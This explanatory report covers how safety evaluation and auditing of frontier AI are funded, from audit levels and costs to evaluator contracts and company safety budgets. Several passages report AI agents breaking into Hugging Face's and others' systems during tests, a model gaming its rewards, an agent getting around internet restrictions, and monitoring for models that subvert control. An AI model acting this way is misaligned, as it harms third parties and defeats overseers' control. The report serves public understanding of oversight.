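# How safety evaluation and auditing of frontier AI are paid for

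## What safety evaluation and auditing involve and what they cost

Frontier AI developers are the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. In 2026 they include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, though the list changes as the technology advances. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) counts a system as frontier if it performs no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of general tests. The skills that let such a model write software or help in a laboratory could also help someone attack a computer network or make a biological weapon. Developers therefore test their models for danger, and some let outsiders test them too.

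Safety evaluation and auditing require specialists, computing power and sometimes a laboratory. The money comes from developers, charitable donors, governments, commercial customers and investors, and funds that several companies pay into. In a few places, the law now requires developers to spend money on this work. Whoever pays can influence which tests are run, how long they last and who reads the results.

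### Evaluation, audit and assurance

A safety evaluation tests what a model can do, or tends to do, that could cause serious harm. In a 2025 call for proposals, Open Philanthropy, a large American donor now called Coefficient Giving, used "evaluation" to mean the whole process of measuring a model, including the test conditions, the tasks and the method of grading. For example, the non-profit SecureBio tested the biology skills of OpenAI's Astra model before its public release. When a model does well on a test like that, the developer may train it to refuse certain requests from the public, or may hold back the release.

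In a third-party safety audit, as Brundage and colleagues define it, an outside body verifies particular claims by a developer, such as the amount of computing used in a training run, and evaluates the developer's systems and practices against standards, the law and the company's own policies. The definition also requires "deep, secure access to non-public information", which most current testing lacks, so the examples they give are pilots. In one, Anthropic asked METR, a non-profit evaluator funded mainly by donations, to review its report on the risk that its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models might commit sabotage. METR examined the company's method and its evidence, including test results and descriptions of safeguards.

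The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own industry body, describes a looser arrangement in which outside assessments can confirm evaluations or claims about critical capabilities and safeguards "in appropriate contexts". The scope of an assessment affects its cost, because an outsider who repeats one test needs far less time than one who reads a company's decision records and interviews its staff.

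Assurance is the broader work of giving other people justified confidence in an AI system, and it includes testing, auditing, certification and insurance. A familiar product is the SOC 2 report, in which an accounting firm examines how a company protects its customers' data. Some leading AI developers already buy these reports, and the market for them is mature. A SOC 2 report covers information security but does not assess whether a model could help someone make a weapon.

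### Four levels of audit

Some audits support stronger conclusions than others. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) and roughly estimate the price of each. At higher levels, the auditor has more access and could catch more kinds of error or deceit.

| Level | Length | What auditors see | What they could still miss | Rough price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of the model, through the online interface (API); a small amount of internal information | Deliberate concealment; undisclosed systems | $300,000–600,000 |
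| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Part of the model's inner workings; safety documents; decision records; staff in several departments | Hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models in full; training data; any process or decision the auditor chooses | Deceit that corrupts the monitoring tools themselves | Several million dollars a year |
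| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | The same, with tamper-evident records and unannounced inspections | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

Brundage and colleagues call these prices highly uncertain. Nobody has yet carried out an AAL-3 or AAL-4 audit. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought the technology might be ready in early 2027 for AAL-3 and late 2027 for AAL-4 if heavy investment began soon. They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for every frontier system and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. At their prices, yearly AAL-2 audits of ten developers would cost at least about $10 million a year, well below the £66 million a year they report for Britain's AI Security Institute. The $10 million excludes the time of the developers' own staff.

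The conditions on payment also become stricter at each level. An AAL-1 auditor only has to disclose conflicts of interest. At AAL-2, the auditor should earn revenue from a range of clients. At AAL-3, the fee must come from someone other than the company under audit, so the strongest audits in the scheme depend on a source of funding that barely exists today.

Evaluators sometimes get much less time than they need. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* cites SecureBio's own disclosure about Astra, which says that OpenAI agreed to five business days of testing and SecureBio received four. SecureBio cut the scope of its work to fit. According to AEF-1, a voluntary standard among evaluators, an independent evaluation often needs 20 business days or more.

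### Where the money comes from

The developer pays for in-house testing, in which its own staff evaluate its models. It may also hire an outside evaluator or fund the creation of a test. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* describes a case in which OpenAI commissioned 300 questions for FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems. OpenAI owns those questions and can see the solutions to all but 50 of them. FrontierMath measures mathematical skill and has no direct bearing on danger, but the arrangement shows how a company can come to own a test used to evaluate its own products.

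Outside evaluators often have several kinds of income. In its *2025 in Review*, SecureBio listed a multi-year grant from Coefficient Giving, several grants from the Frontier Model Forum, projects for frontier developers, and fees for licensing its tests. Epoch AI, a research institute, publicly lists paid engagements with Google DeepMind, OpenAI, the European Union's AI Office, and two investors, Sequoia Capital Global Equities and Bridgewater's AIA Labs. The investors paid for research and advice, so their money supports safety testing only indirectly, by keeping an evaluator in business.

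Pooled money, which several companies or donors supply together, remains rare. The Frontier Model Forum joined Sentinel Bio, a non-profit concerned with pandemics, to fund a large laboratory trial of whether AI helps beginners do biological work, according to the forum's *Latest from the FMF*. The trial's report, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), says that each funder had one representative on the advisory board and that the researchers consulted them on aspects of the design, but that neither funder had authority over the design or conduct of the study.

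According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), Illinois's SB 315 requires large frontier developers to retain a third party for an independent audit every year. Each developer must buy its own audit under this law, whereas a levy would collect money from the whole industry and let someone else choose the auditor.

It is hard for outsiders to see how much testing each funding source supports. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a study from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), examines 75 public system cards, the reports that developers publish with their models and that list the safety tests done. It traces every evaluation cited in the cards to the organisation that ran it and to that organisation's funders. The cards cite 519 evaluations, about seven per card. Of these, 68%, or roughly 350, were internal. The remaining 166 or so average just over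 two per card, and the same few evaluators recur across developers. Some developers fund the evaluators that help to assess them.

The money for this outside evaluation comes repeatedly from a small set of philanthropic, corporate and government sources. Some repetition would occur in so small a field even if funders chose evaluators at random. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* therefore tests how often random assignment would produce a funding network as concentrated as the real one. It reports concentration significantly above the chance level, so the small size of the field cannot be the whole explanation. The test does not identify the cause. Funders may follow one another's judgement, or only a few may be interested in the subject.

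This kind of study can count only disclosed funding, and the gaps could bias the result in either direction. Missing a payment from a developer would make the network seem more independent than it is, while missing a small donor would make it seem more concentrated. Some developers, including Google DeepMind according to Brundage and colleagues, also withhold the names of their outside testers, so nobody can trace who funds those testers. The 68% is a share of tests, not of spending, and a ten-minute questionnaire counts as much as a year-long trial.

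### What an evaluation costs

Staff are the first expense and the hardest to increase quickly. In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues estimated that specialised organisations had only a few hundred full-time employees working on third-party safety assessment of frontier AI. They estimated that METR had 21 to 50 staff and that Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had 15 to 20. The biology trial took four people more than a year of dedicated work. One of its organisers, writing for METR (2026), argued that the main obstacle to more such trials is a shortage of talent, above all people who can run complicated operations, and that cost is less of a deterrent than outsiders assume. If that is right, a sudden increase in funding would produce few additional studies in its first year.

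Evaluators also pay people to attempt the tasks they set for a model, because a score means little without a human comparison. For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR used attempts by professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Their screens and audio were recorded to prevent cheating, and they earned bonuses for finishing and for finishing faster than others. METR kept 286 successful attempts out of about 460, so an evaluator has to budget for more attempts than it can use. The discarded attempts included failures, runs with problems such as the use of forbidden AI tools, and work on tasks outside the study.

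Having people attempt the test tasks can be expensive. The newsletter Understanding AI describes one METR problem, speeding up a piece of financial software, that takes a human programmer about eight hours. At the $150 hourly wage METR assumed in a later study of AI research work, a single successful attempt would cost $1,200. RE-Bench, METR's test of research engineering, required 71 attempts by experts, each limited to eight hours. At the same wage, those attempts would cost up to about $85,000, not including the cost of running any models.

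Trials that measure how much a model helps a person cost even more. The biology trial randomly assigned 153 novices to a group with access to AI models or a group with only the internet. They worked in a biosafety level 2 laboratory, equipped for moderately hazardous organisms, in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. According to METR, the trial cost $1.9 million, or about $12,400 per participant. The models showed signs of helping with individual steps but made no significant difference to success across the three core tasks together, which surprised many experts. Written biology tests can cost more or less than the trial. METR puts the cost of LAB-Bench at $2.9 million and that of VCT at an estimated $0.4 million. Most of a trial's cost is fixed, so testing an additional model adds little once the participants are in place.

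Computing is the expense with the best published prices. Older benchmarks, which are standard sets of test items, asked models for short answers. Newer ones test agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out tasks with many steps. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2026) reports 21,730 runs of nine models on nine agent benchmarks, which cost about $40,000 in total. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), an article on the website of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, collects further prices as of April 2026. Running one model through GAIA, a benchmark of web and document tasks, can cost $2,829. Running one through PaperBench, in which an agent must reproduce 20 research papers, costs about $9,500, including the fee for the AI model that grades the work.

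Evaluators usually need to run a test more than once, because an agent may succeed on the first try and fail on the next. On one customer-service benchmark, agents that solved 60% of tasks in a single run solved only 25% consistently across eight runs. Repeating the leaderboard exercise eight times would raise its cost from $40,000 to about $320,000. A university group would struggle to pay that, and Hugging Face warns that reliable measurement may end up inside the companies that build the models. For a professional evaluator, though, a single $40,000 run is a modest part of an audit worth $300,000 or more, and some evaluators receive free credits to use developers' models. According to NPR, METR has disclosed that it uses companies' products without paying for all the computing, and that this gives it a reason to stay on good terms with them.

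Secure access is harder to price. A developer that shows outsiders its unreleased models and internal records risks leaks and theft, so both sides need monitored devices, rooms on company premises or software that lets a tester examine a model without copying it. Brundage and colleagues mention software of this kind that its makers tested with Anthropic and the British institute, but only on small models that were not in commercial use. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* notes that most outside evaluators still work without seeing a developer's live internal systems. Embedded evaluators, who work inside the company, are a very recent exception.

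Some tests also need materials that evaluators may be unable to get even if they have the money. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, described a client that wanted a harder version of a cybersecurity benchmark, in which models must find and exploit serious software flaws that nobody has published. Canal said that his team would have to buy information about such flaws, that each can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and that the Russian and North Korean governments also bid for them. Twenty flaws at that price would cost $1 million to $2 million. The price range comes from one supplier. One frontier developer dismissed the concern, telling Canal that its model could find new flaws by itself.

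### Why harder tests cost more as models improve

A test stops being informative once every strong model passes it. Evaluators must then write harder tasks, which in practice are usually longer. METR's main measure is the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete with a 50% success rate. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) enlarged METR's collection from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number that take humans eight hours or more from 14 to 31. METR had measured human times for only five of those 31 and relied on estimates for the rest. Despite the additions, METR's February 2026 progress report described the collection as nearly saturated.

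Longer tasks cost more for both human professionals and AI systems to attempt. At METR's assumed wage, a task that takes a professional a forty-hour week costs $6,000 per successful attempt, five times as much as the eight-hour task. In a 2026 test of research skill, METR allowed up to $10,000 in computing and running costs for each AI run, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*.

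Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies the risk of losing control of AI, found that running costs per task have risen sharply because models now finish longer tasks. But for tasks at the edge of a model's ability, running costs have stayed at roughly 3% of the cost of human labour. Evaluators still have to pay the higher cost per task, and having people do the same tasks for comparison may well cost more than running the model.

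The usual ways of saving money also work less well on difficult tests. Researchers found they could cut the computing for some short-answer benchmarks by a factor of 100 to 200 and still rank the models in nearly the same order. For agent benchmarks, the best reduction Hugging Face reports is a factor of 2 to 3.5, because each task is long and variable. No general shortcut exists for tests that require an agent to train another model. Sharing detailed results would save money, since developers, academics and auditors now often pay separately for the same runs.

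The change is clearest in biology. While models did worse than experts on written tests, developers could use these cheap tests to help rule out danger. By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, so a written test was no longer enough to rule out danger. The organiser who wrote for METR proposes a laboratory trial about every six months, which would cost close to $4 million a year at the price of the first trial. Experience could lower the price, but trials with teams of experts would be harder to run than trials with novices. More money would also not solve the problem of timing, since developers launched four new frontier models during the eight-week trial.

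### The Hugging Face incident of July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems while OpenAI was testing their safety, before any public release. Axios reported that the agents acted autonomously. It quoted Marius Hobbhahn, the head of Apollo Research, who argued that public release is no longer the important barrier because a misaligned model can already do damage during training or a developer's internal evaluations.

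## What AI companies spend on testing their own models

Developers themselves ran 68% of the evaluations cited in their system cards, but no frontier developer appears to publish what this work costs. Anthropic's October 2026 filing to sell shares to the public gave outsiders their best view of its finances. According to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues*, the company spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, or 55% of its revenue. That sum covers building, testing and running models for customers, and press accounts of the filing give no separate figure for safety. Testing's share could be well above or below 1%, but at 1% it would cost about $90 million in six months, roughly what Britain's AI Security Institute receives in a year.

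### How a company sets its safety budget

In-house testing takes staff, computing and time. Cash may be a developer's least scarce resource. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, notes that Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion on hand. Engineers and chips are harder to get, and those used for testing could be building or running products instead. The economist Li Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, quotes Anthropic's description of its computing as "a single, fungible pool", which the company divides among research, model development, customers and internal use. Anthropic also states that demand for computing has historically exceeded its capacity. Safety tests therefore probably use chip time that a customer or a training team wanted.

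Companies also have little time for testing. A test that finds a problem can delay a launch, and even one that finds nothing takes up days in which a rival may release first. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that Anthropic admitted new models could arrive too quickly for the company to evaluate and safeguard them.

Spending on testing also has to grow with the amount of training to be checked. In reinforcement learning, a developer trains a model in "environments", which contain tasks and the software that grades them. The model is rewarded for success, but a faulty environment can reward it for cheating. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that by spring 2026 the company was producing environments faster than it could vet them. Automated tools flagged suspicious ones, but a person had to judge each flag, and the reviewers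 fell behind. A company can therefore end up checking a smaller share of its training even if it doesn't cut its safety staff.

### OpenAI's pledge of 20% of its computing

One developer, OpenAI, did try to set aside a fixed share of its computing power for safety. On 5 July 2023 it announced a team called Superalignment to find ways of controlling AI systems much smarter than people. The announcement, *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), dedicated "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to the problem. The plan included some testing, such as deliberately training misaligned models to see whether the team's methods would detect them. But the pledge was mainly for research on future systems, and OpenAI described the team's work as an addition to its existing work on the safety of products like ChatGPT.

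The promise covered 20% of the computing power OpenAI had "secured to date" in July 2023, so the promised amount would become a smaller share of the total as the company grew. If OpenAI's computing power quadrupled, that amount would be 5% of the new total. OpenAI also set no yearly schedule. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024), an investigation for Fortune, cites a source who said the team never learned how to calculate its share. The promise could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1% to 2% for three years and most of the total in the fourth.

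Kahn spoke to about six people familiar with the team's work, and all said it never received anything close to 20%. The team drew its computing power from OpenAI's ordinary budget, which the company reassessed every quarter. Researchers could request extra "flex" capacity between reviews, but the sources said OpenAI's leaders routinely refused the team's requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and others, including Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, took part in the decisions. The lack of computing power held back the team's more ambitious projects, though the team did publish experiments in which a weaker model controlled a stronger one.

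Internal politics apparently also contributed to the team's shortage of computing power. Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI cofounder who led the team with Jan Leike, had enough influence to argue for its computing needs. In November 2023 he voted to dismiss Sam Altman, the chief executive, who soon returned. Five of Kahn's sources said the shortage got worse after that, but another said it had existed from the start.

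The sources were anonymous, and OpenAI did not answer Kahn's request for comment. But Leike made much the same complaint under his own name when he resigned in May 2024, writing that his team was sometimes "struggling for compute". OpenAI could argue that computing used elsewhere in the company might count towards the 20%, because it said in its announcement that it expected many teams to contribute. It does not seem to have published a count that includes those teams.

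OpenAI disbanded the team of about 25 people that month and reassigned its members. Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, responded to Leike by promising rigorous testing and more attention to the safety of models under development. Kahn's account of their reply includes no new percentage. The commitments OpenAI made after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were about when training could continue. Staff can check those more easily than a share of computing over four years.

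### Staff moves and training pauses in 2026

Anthropic's largest known transfer of staff to safety-related work began in early April 2026, when its security team took charge of a company-wide effort to strengthen its defences. The effort took priority over other work where necessary, including research. Roughly 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy, some researchers left model training to work on safeguards, and product teams stopped developing most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before it could return to its old work, and most had done so by early summer. Anthropic described the transfer on 31 August, a month after disclosing that its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests that summer, but the transfer had begun before those incidents.

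Anthropic gave no cost for the transfer, but it can be estimated. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* gives revenue of $33 billion for the first nine months of 2026 and $6.6 million per employee over the previous 12 months. Those figures imply at least 5,000 employees, so 150 engineers would be around 3% of the workforce. At the $150 an hour that METR assumed for AI research work, three months of their time would cost about $12 million. Anthropic's engineers may well cost several times that, but their wages would still be small compared with $8.95 billion of computing. Postponing features may have cost Anthropic more than the wages did.

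The company also interrupted training several times. In February it discarded three days of training on its Mythos Preview model, which had begun to game its rewards. In April it stopped all changes to its training environments for about a month, found problems in more than 10% of the environments, and rebuilt its review system. After the July disclosures it paused higher-risk environments for several weeks. Most training had resumed by the end of August, though some environments still needed human review.

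NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO* describes a longer delay. Anthropic put off pre-training a new model, the long first stage in which a model learns from a very large body of data, for more than a month while it improved its protection against theft. The company warned investors that pauses like this could delay revenue and leave it behind its competitors. If the chips meant for training can also serve customers, Anthropic can use them that way until training starts, and the main drawback is that the new model arrives later.

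The transfer of engineers was temporary, but some of the new checks will cost money for as long as Anthropic trains models. The company now runs automated monitors that can stop a model when it tries to escape a test, and it required every repaired environment to pass a fresh review before use. To show the value of such checks, Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 environments it knew allowed cheating. In simulations, that model attacked computer systems and tampered with its own rewards, while the company's public models did nothing as severe. The experiment is good evidence that faulty environments are dangerous, but weaker evidence of how much harm the spring's work prevented, because Anthropic picked only bad environments for it.

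OpenAI's pauses followed incidents more closely. After the break-in at Hugging Face, it paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models close to deployment (Axios, August 2026). Its largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). In September it paused again, halting other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. The Press Trust of India (September 2026) traced that decision to an agent that got around internet restrictions during training on 20 September, while the Associated Press (September 2026) linked it to agents that probed American government websites over the summer.

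The cost of either OpenAI pause does not seem to be public. Both companies' pauses were meant to make testing safer, but they also covered some evaluations, which temporarily reduced the amount of testing.

OpenAI said that it would resume only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards in place, a judgment it would make itself. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023; published in Science in May 2024) had proposed a more demanding condition, called a safety case. A developer would have to present a structured argument, backed by evidence, that its risks stay within acceptable limits. Governments would set those limits and employ experts and outside auditors to assess the argument. If developers had to make a safety case before every large training run, testing would become a regular cost of training instead of something that expands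 after an accident.

### The call for one-third of research budgets

Bengio and colleagues also called on major technology companies and public funders to devote at least one-third of their AI research and development budgets to safety and ethical use. They argued that problems such as dishonest output and unpredictable behaviour in new situations would probably not disappear as models grew, and so needed dedicated research. They saw some hope that more effort would produce results, because few people had worked on many of these problems. They estimated that only 1% to 3% of AI publications concerned safety. They also argued that preparing too late would be far worse than preparing too early, though they accepted that technical work might not solve the problems in time.

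"Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress" gives no calculation for its recommendation that companies spend at least one-third of their AI research and development budgets on safety. It calls that share "comparable" to spending on capabilities, but a company that spent exactly one-third on safety could still spend twice as much on everything else. The share of AI publications that are about safety is also a poor guide to company budgets, because companies keep much of their research private and papers vary widely in cost.

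Gan's economic model gives a rough estimate of how long the proposal would delay AI development. The model assumes a developer uses 50% of its computing for capability research, 5% for safety research and 45% for serving customers. The 5% is an assumption from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, not a measurement. Safety therefore gets about 9% of research computing. To raise that share to one-third, a developer would have to move about 13 percentage points of its total computing from capability research to safety. In the model, the speed of research rises with the square root of the computing devoted to it, so a 27% cut in capability computing slows capability research by about 14%. The most advanced stage in the model would then arrive after almost 20 months instead of 18.

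A developer may refuse even a two-month delay if it expects a rival to use the time. The estimate also covers only computing, while research budgets include staff, and a shortage of skilled people could make the real adjustment slower.

The closest thing to a measured share since the proposal comes from one frontier developer's 2026 accounts. Gan calculates from these accounts that at least 73% of the developer's spending on computing went to uses other than serving paying customers. Those uses include capability research, so the figure doesn't show how much went to safety. It does suggest that a developer could find more computing for safety without taking it from customers.

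Any required share would need a useful definition of safety spending, which is hard to write. Gan points out that safety research is difficult to tell apart from capability research and can advance capabilities. A training environment that no longer rewards cheating makes a model safer and probably a better product too. The 150 engineers at Anthropic worked partly on reliability, which customers would want even if the model posed no danger. Including "ethical use" widens the category further, so a company under pressure to reach one-third could meet much of the requirement by relabelling work it already does.

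Developers can publish goals instead of percentages of their budgets. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* sets public goals for security, safeguards, alignment and policy, many of which need work across the company. Outsiders can more easily judge whether a company has met a specific goal than whether it has spent a third of its budget well. But the company sets its own goals and can choose ones that are cheap to meet.

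### What pushes spending down and up

Competition gives developers a strong reason to spend less on testing. A company bears the whole cost of delaying its own model, while much of the harm from a dangerous model would fall on other people. Bengio and colleagues warn that companies may therefore cut corners, keeping the rewards of AI while society deals with the consequences. Anthropic told investors that its safety measures may slow its progress against competitors and affect its revenue growth, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026). Anthropic's revenue rose from $1.16 billion in the first half of 2025 to $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, so a month without a new model puts far more money at risk than it did a year earlier.

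Mowshowitz argues that the filing plays down Anthropic's willingness to bear real costs for safety. He also reads the filing as a sign that the company will accept embedded evaluators on its own but will not slow the frontier unless the whole industry does. Anthropic has publicly asked for a verifiable way to coordinate the pace of development. This makes commercial sense because a company that slows down alone may lose its lead. But if every developer reasons this way, each can support a slowdown in principle while keeping to its own schedule.

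Other commercial pressures favour more testing. The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* quotes Anthropic's warning that it may have to "withdraw, retrain, or modify deployed models at significant expense" if it discovers a dangerous ability after release. Finding the ability before release would often be cheaper. Two business customers supply about a fifth of Anthropic's revenue, so losing either one over a model failure would be costly. Anthropic also told investors that it could face lawsuits over harm its models cause. Bengio and colleagues want the law to hold developers responsible for harm they could reasonably have foreseen and prevented, which would give developers another reason to invest in safety.

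These incentives work best for failures that are fairly common and easy to trace, such as a leak of customer data. They are weaker for a rare catastrophe. The damage might exceed everything the company owns, and any damage beyond that point costs its shareholders nothing. A developer guided only by lawsuits and customers would probably test reliability thoroughly but spend too little on testing for the dangers that safety evaluation is mainly meant to find.

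Anthropic's legal form may partly correct for this. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) explains that the company, as a public benefit corporation, must balance its shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly. This duty lets directors spend money on safety that shareholders might prefer to keep, but it sets no minimum for such spending. A trust whose members have no financial stake in the company can generally elect a majority of the board.

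The wish to avoid regulation can also lead a company to spend more on testing, because thorough testing strengthens its case against being regulated. Bengio and colleagues propose that regulators use the best voluntary commitments in the industry to help write standards for every developer. A company that had already paid for good testing would then gain from regulation, because its competitors would have to pay for such testing too.

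## Outside evaluators paid by the companies they assess

Developers also bring in outsiders to test their models. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing*, the company has supported independent tests of early versions of its models since GPT-4. For GPT-5, outside teams examined subjects such as deception, cyberattacks and planning laboratory work. Stan Ventures, a digital marketing company that summarised OpenAI's terms, reports that the testers received funding or subsidised computing. OpenAI promised that payment would never depend on favourable results, and it reviewed drafts only for confidential or risky material.

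These evaluations usually came late in a model's development. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that outside evaluators often get 10 to 14 days' notice to test a model before its release. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let evaluators work inside their companies while models were still in training.

### From pledges to contracts

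On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies should improve their models more slowly, and pledged to bring independent evaluators into Anthropic. Sam Altman pledged the same day to give evaluators at OpenAI "employee-like access", according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). Both companies had recently disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' computers during tests.

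Anthropic was the first to sign up an evaluator, announcing on 18 September in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, would lead the evaluation. Faculty's staff will test Anthropic's models and safeguards and assess whether the models behave as their developers intend. Anthropic promised them access comparable to an employee's, so that they can watch models in training, follow release decisions and talk directly to staff. They can also check whether Anthropic keeps its safety commitments.

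Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in capacity for this work. Spread evenly, Anthropic's share would be $200 million a year, more than twice the budget of Britain's AI Security Institute but about 1% of what Anthropic was spending on computing in early 2026. An expected investment is less binding than a signed fee, and "capacity" could include hiring and tools that have little to do with testing Anthropic's own models. The deal is not exclusive, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic partners with Accenture on embedded evaluation*, so Accenture can sell what it builds to other developers.

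The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that Anthropic said it would fund Accenture's evaluation directly because the work was important and urgent, but that in the long term "funding should come from pooled or government sources". Anthropic was also talking to METR, which refuses payment from AI companies, and to other non-profits about trying parts of embedded evaluation that the non-profits would pay for themselves.

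The same day, more than 100 AI researchers, including the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, signed a public letter on what makes an embedded evaluator independent. They wanted evaluators that frontier developers do not own or govern, that have no other significant business with those developers, and whose payment does not depend on their findings. They did not ask evaluators to refuse all payment from developers. Accenture probably fails the condition about other business, because it also works with another part of Anthropic to encourage companies to adopt Anthropic's tools. NPR found no mention of this possible conflict in either firm's press release.

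OpenAI published its principles for outside safety assessments before it named any assessors. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, counts four areas of work and seven principles, including time for OpenAI to fix problems before an assessor publishes them. Punto Informatico's *OpenAI permetterà la valutazione dei modelli a terze parti* lists the four areas as safety cases, critical safeguards, dangerous capabilities and serious incidents of misalignment. OpenAI also wanted both sides to agree on the scope of each assessment, and access to be proportionate, within limits set by law, security and intellectual property. Employees usually have broader access, because they can follow a problem into areas that nobody listed at the start.

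On 29 September, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed a one-page White House accord, pledging to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess their safety practices. The pledge is voluntary, although President Trump called the accord "morally binding". CNBC (2026) reported that nobody had yet settled how to fund such evaluators, how much they would see or whom they would report to. A company could probably satisfy the pledge by choosing a firm itself and giving it a narrow task.

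On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations. Apollo Research would look for models that secretly work against their developers. METR would look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date. Transluce, a non-profit, would assess OpenAI's own alignment tests, and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, would help monitor training. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes a passage in which OpenAI presented the work as support for its commitments under the accord. The blogger Mowshowitz noticed that OpenAI did not mention Altman's pledge, which promised more.

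### The terms compared

The developer chose the evaluator in all of these arrangements. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI, reports in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) that in many cases OpenAI also approves the individual members of the evaluator's team.

| Arrangement | Who pays, and how | Length | Who chose the evaluator | Access | Control over publication |
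|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faculty at Anthropic | Anthropic funds the work directly | Investment planned over five years | Anthropic | Comparable to an employee's | No agreed standard for reporting yet |
| Apollo at OpenAI | OpenAI supplies computing and tools; no fee reported | Four months | OpenAI | Selected models, training data and monitoring records; approved staff | Apollo publishes its conclusions; OpenAI may have confidential evidence removed |
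| METR at OpenAI | METR takes no company money; OpenAI supplies agreed resources | No length reported | OpenAI | Model versions, test results and monitoring records from one training run | Subject to OpenAI's disclosure periods |
| Transluce at OpenAI | OpenAI supplies computing and tools; no fee reported | Six weeks; about eight more planned for early 2027 | OpenAI | Selected models, alignment tests and safety documents; approved researchers | Transluce cannot publish results on models used only inside OpenAI |
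| Goodfire at OpenAI | No fee reported | No length reported | OpenAI | "Deep access" to internal models and systems | Goodfire will publish findings, but mainly serves OpenAI's researchers |

Outsiders cannot tell how much of Apollo's or Goodfire's income depends on OpenAI because the fees are not published. Free computing from a developer is also in-kind compensation, although an evaluator has little choice but to test an unreleased model on the developer's machines.

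### What Apollo agreed to

Apollo has described its terms in some detail. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) sets out a plan for six people to work within OpenAI for four months. They are investigating "subversion", in which a model tries to undermine its developers' efforts to align or control it or its successors. Apollo and OpenAI agreed on four claims to check:

- Training did not give models an incentive to subvert control.
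- Demanding tests do not bring out subversion.
- Models have not attempted it while OpenAI was using them internally.
- Monitors could detect the reasoning behind an attempt.

At the $150 an hour that METR assumed for AI research work, six people working full time for four months would cost about $620,000. That is slightly above the estimated price of a limited audit and well below the $1 million or more for a moderate one. OpenAI could easily afford that, but the pilot is a much bigger commitment for Apollo. Apollo had an estimated 15 to 20 staff in January 2026, so six people would have been at least 30% of its workforce.

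Apollo's team can see relevant code and data, and the results of training runs, including the rewards a model received and any available record of its reasoning. They can also send questions to checkpoints, which are versions of a model saved during training. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, which relays a TechCrunch report, reports that this access covers only the agreed claims, models and periods. OpenAI may withhold information if sharing it would be technically infeasible, create a security risk or expose intellectual property, but it agreed not to do so merely because the information could make the company look bad.

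Conversations with staff are more restricted. OpenAI selects the employees who may talk to Apollo, though Apollo can suggest names. If anyone else approaches the team, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), which republishes an NPR report. Employees therefore cannot use the pilot to report a problem without OpenAI's knowledge.

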